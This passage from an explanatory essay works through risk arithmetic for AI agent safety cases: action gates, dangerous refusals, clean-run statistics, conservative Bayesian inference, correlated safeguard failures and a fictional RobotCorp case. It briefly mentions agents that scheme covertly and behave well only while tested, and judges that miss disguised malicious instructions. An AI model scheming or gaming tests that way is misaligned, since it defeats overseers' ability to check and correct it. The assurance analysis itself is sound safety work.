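| Total | | 0.001711 |

The total residual risk is about 0.0017, or one run in 580. Making the gate ten times more reliable would reduce it by about 0.05%, while halving the rate of unsound approvals would reduce it by 29%. With these figures, a developer should prioritize improving the approved set over improving the gate.

The developer also knows some of these numbers much better than others. Exhaustive tests can support the estimate of the gate's error rate, but the estimated rate of unsound approvals rests largely on judgement. If the rate of unsound approvals could be anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01, the total could be between 0.0008 and 0.0107.

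A small risk per run can still mean regular harm. As *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explains, the expected number of failures is the failure probability multiplied by the number of uses. At 1,000 releases a year, a risk of up to 0.0017 per run means up to 1.7 expected harmful releases. The result depends on what counts as a failure, so a developer should calculate separate totals for different types, such as slow pages and double charges.

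Two risks with the same average probability per run can also need different treatment. A probability of 0.00001 for a missed channel might combine a 1% chance that such a channel exists with a 1-in-1,000 chance per run that the agent would use it if it did. A single thorough search could remove most of that risk, but it would do little about a gate fault that occurs at random in one run out of 100,000.

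### When refusing is dangerous

The term for harmful refusals has three factors: how often the gate refuses something, how often the refusal comes at a point where stopping is dangerous, and how often recovery then fails. If the gate refuses an action in 4% of runs, 5% of those refusals come at a dangerous point, and recovery fails in 10% of those cases, the probability is

0.04 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0002.

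A narrower approved set that causes refusals in 15% of runs would raise this to 0.00075 if the other two factors stayed the same. The narrower set would probably also contain fewer unsafe sequences, so the developer has to compare the two changes.

The half-finished transfer is a simple case of a dangerous refusal, because the gate correctly blocks a credit to the wrong account after 100 euros have already left account A.

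Refusal is even harder to make safe when the agent controls something continuously. Suppose an agent adjusts the cooling of a food warehouse every minute. If the gate refuses a command, the valve stays where the last command left it while the temperature keeps changing. The warehouse's safety case should therefore use a failure rate over time, stating how often per year the cooling goes without a valid command and for how long.

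Developers have three main remedies.

The developer marks each state of the state machine as safe or unsafe to stop in. Before the agent leaves a safe state, the gate checks as much of the remaining sequence as it can. For a bank transfer, it could require the agent to name the recipient before the debit, then check that the recipient's account exists and that the approval won't expire in the next few minutes. The gate would then refuse a mistyped account number while the money was still in the sender's account. These checks don't help if the agent crashes after the debit.

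A **compensating action** cancels the effect of an earlier action. If no credit follows the debit from A within a minute, conventional software could return the money to A. The developer shouldn't leave this to the agent, which may have crashed or given up. Each return also needs its own identifier, so that repeating the request after a lost reply doesn't pay A twice. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The developer can put these last, so that a later refusal can't leave the sequence half finished after they have run.

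Handover to a person works only if the person has enough time. Suppose a warehouse is 10 degrees below its temperature limit and warms by half a degree per minute, which leaves 20 minutes. If the alarm takes 2 minutes to reach an engineer, who then needs 10 minutes to log in and 5 to understand the problem, only 3 minutes remain to fix it. With half the temperature margin, the handover would fail. A simple thermostat should therefore take over first, much as a basic autopilot does in run-time assurance for aircraft.

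Drills can show how often a handover fails, but a few drills give only a rough estimate. If the handover fails in 2 of 20 drills, the estimated failure rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the release agent has completed *n* runs without harm. If each run has the same probability *p* of harm and the runs are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that the record can't exclude at 95% confidence:

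*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the probability of harm per run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row comes from Taneja and Weber's *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which criticises the common rule that an agent may perform a type of action unattended after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber work for a company that built its own gate for agents, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that gate.

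At 50 runs a day, 3,000 runs take two months and 30,000 take 20 months. One harmful run raises the number needed for the 1-in-1,000 claim from about 3,000 to about 4,700, and a second raises it to about 6,300. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies trained by reinforcement learning, also finds that the required number of trials grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. In its example, about 45 trials without a failure were enough, but only to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

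A clean record is evidence about the whole arrangement that produced it. If an engineer approved every release, the record is partly evidence about the engineer, so it can't justify removing the engineer. Runs that caused harm nobody noticed are also recorded as clean.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and the result can change greatly if they aren't. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters, the probability *x* that a test fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If *x* = 0.001 and the tests are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is 5%. If *x* stays the same but λ is 0.9, failures come in clusters of ten on average, and the chance of 3,000 clean tests rises to 74%. If λ = 1, the chance is 1 − *x* however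 many tests the developer runs.

Failures of an approved set are likely to cluster. If the payment provider changes how it treats repeated requests, every release may cause double charges until someone notices. A thousand clean releases before that change are closer to a single observation of how the provider treats repeated requests than to a thousand independent ones.

### Two arguments from 1993

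Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much an observer with no prior knowledge of a system can learn from watching it run. After *t*₀ hours without failure, they calculated the probability of another *t* clean hours as

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* = *t*₀, this gives the even chance that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. After 1,000 clean hours, the probability of a further million clean hours is about 0.1%, so an observer who requires a million needs strong grounds for confidence before testing starts.

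Littlewood and Strigini then looked for such grounds and found each of them limited. One is a development method's track record. If all *n* systems built with a method have succeeded, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, the ninth system still has a 10% chance of falling short.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Similarly, a sequence newly added to an approved set can introduce a fault, and it has no track record of its own.

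In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long engineers would have to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission before it failed. The first failure would take more than a million years on average if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

Butler and Finelli also identified an exception. A system that receives one input a month, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because flight controls receive about ten inputs a second. A gate may be much closer to the exception. To show an error rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without an error, which take three and a half days at a tenth of a second each. The tests must resemble the agent's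 real requests, and the developer needs a reliable way to determine the right answer to each one. For a gate with 40 cases, a table of answers would be enough. Testing whether releases harm customers is much slower, because a realistic test needs customers.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still defended their earlier main conclusion. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, although others had cited them for one. Faster computers had made much larger simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the software that judges the results.

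Some engineers had meanwhile rejected failure probabilities for design faults altogether. Others said regulators were right to certify aircraft software without evidence of a 10⁻⁹ failure probability, since nobody could demonstrate one. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups, because anyone who prefers one certification method to another still has to argue that it leads to fewer accidents. They wanted safety cases to put more weight on the probability that a system contains no faults.

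### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines test results with prior beliefs, but few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution over possible failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs they can justify, and calculates the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs would give.

In a simple case, the assessor has confidence θ that a component is free of faults and wants to show that its failure probability is at most *b*. The least favourable distribution puts all the remaining doubt just above *b*, where clean tests are least likely to expose it. After *n* independent clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

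θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*).

For *b* = 1 in 10,000, an assessor who starts with θ = 50% needs about 29,400 clean tests to reach 95% confidence, nearly as many as in the earlier calculation. With θ = 90%, about 7,500 are enough. With θ = 95%, the assessor needs no clean tests, so the argument depends entirely on the evidence for θ.

This favours simple protective components. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing a vehicle's machine learning with a separate safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, because that verification justifies stronger prior beliefs. An assessor might likewise defend θ = 90% for the decision logic of a small gate. But the approved set of 80 sequences in the earlier example had a 55% chance of containing an unsafe one, so θ for the set would be only 45%, and the assessor would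 need more than 31,000 clean runs.

Salako and Zhao extend the method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that a record with some failures can support more confidence than a perfect one. A perfect record may mean that the system is reliable, or that its failures cluster and the tests happened to miss a cluster. A few scattered failures make clustering less likely.

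*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example of how much old evidence helps after conditions change. The example starts with 80% confidence in a vehicle. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions alone, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, but further old scenarios would add very little. Evidence from the new conditions raises confidence faster. The developer of the release agent should expect something similar after moving the agent to a second website.

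A developer can also limit harm while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators deploy vehicles in stages and recalculate a conservative prediction as safe operation continues. The release agent could start by releasing to 1% of users. To decide when to move to the next stage, the developer could use the worst-case probability of no failures over a given future period, which *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives.

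### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards assumes that they fail independently, whereas adding the probabilities of the five premises requires no assumption about how they are related. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second. Without assuming independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

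Experiments have contradicted the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, and far more of them failed together than independence would predict. For very reliable software, no feasible experiment could establish whether failures are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers could test for 100 years and probably see no simultaneous failure, even if the true rate of such failures were several hundred times higher than independence implies.

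Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two judge models screen emails for malicious instructions. One malicious email in ten is well disguised, and each judge misses half of those but none of the rest, so each misses 5% of malicious emails overall. If their misses among the disguised emails are independent, both judges miss a quarter of those, or 2.5% of all malicious emails. This is ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. If both judges run on the same underlying model, they may miss exactly the same emails, which would raise the joint rate to 5%.

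A shared specification has a similar effect. Suppose the gate and the traffic router both require a review on record, and in one release out of 1,000 the record describes a review that never happened. Both will accept that release. Even if both programs work perfectly, they can't reduce the risk from false records below 1 in 1,000. A third program with the same rule wouldn't help, but a different kind of check, such as automated tests of the code, might.

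For two safeguards *A* and *B*, the correct calculation is

*P*(both fail) = *P*(*A* fails) × *P*(*B* fails, given that *A* has failed).

The developer can estimate the last factor by collecting cases that got past *A* and running *B* on them. If *A* rarely fails, there will be few such cases, so the developer may have to construct some and argue that they are realistic.

### RobotCorp's one in 10,000

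In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues work through a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than 10 million dollars, any death, or more than one casualty, and it includes harm at any time in the life of the products that RobotCorp makes with the agent.

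The case divides this limit among three sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues goals of its own | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The case assigns each harm scenario to exactly one branch so that the limits can be added. Counting a scenario twice would only make the total too high, but leaving one out would invalidate it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their rule on scenarios with mixed causes.

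The scheming branch also has an arithmetic problem. It covers harm through product code and through the company's other systems, such as finance, but the draft allows 1 in 40,000 for product code alone, which is the entire limit.

RobotCorp couldn't support the top claim by observation. Showing a probability below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years. RobotCorp would also have to wait for the last robots to reach the end of their working lives before counting a period as free of harm.

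It would have to divide the claim into measurable parts. Suppose the agent submits 5,000 code changes in three months. A limit of 1 in 40,000 for that period then allows a probability of harm of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per change. If physical limits on a robot's force and speed prevented harm in all but one in 1,000 cases of dangerous code, the probability of dangerous code reaching a robot could be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁶ per change. Demonstrating that from clean changes alone would take about 600,000 changes, or 30 years at the same rate of submission.

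RobotCorp would therefore need several kinds of evidence:

- an analysis of how faulty code could injure someone, with the expected number of dangerous changes;
- tests in which people deliberately insert dangerous code, to measure how much of it gets through;
- tests of the physical limits on exactly the code that got through, because the two safeguards may fail on the same cases;
- records of which version of the model, the surrounding software and the permissions each result applies to.

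A scheming agent might also recognise these tests and behave well only while they last.

RobotCorp couldn't simply reuse a safety case from the model's developer either. Google DeepMind has published one about scheming, but it covers use inside Google and relies on Google's oversight. Its threshold for severe harm, which reviewers took to be over a billion dollars, is also far above RobotCorp's. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, including the conditions under which it holds.

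An approved set would only partly help RobotCorp. A gate could block code from being added to a product until the code has passed its tests, but the code is an argument of the action, and nobody can approve every possible program in advance. Suspending the agent would prevent new changes but wouldn't remove its code from robots already in use.

Barrett and colleagues list the weaknesses of their draft. They haven't derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed their confidence in it. One unresolved objection, which they rate as serious, is that several controls might share a failure mode. They haven't gathered evidence for the new controls, and they consider the case too immature for an analysis of residual risk. They therefore changed the decision that the case supports, so that RobotCorp's head of product development would decide only whether to keep paying for the controls and the evidence,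 and would decide later whether to deploy the agent.
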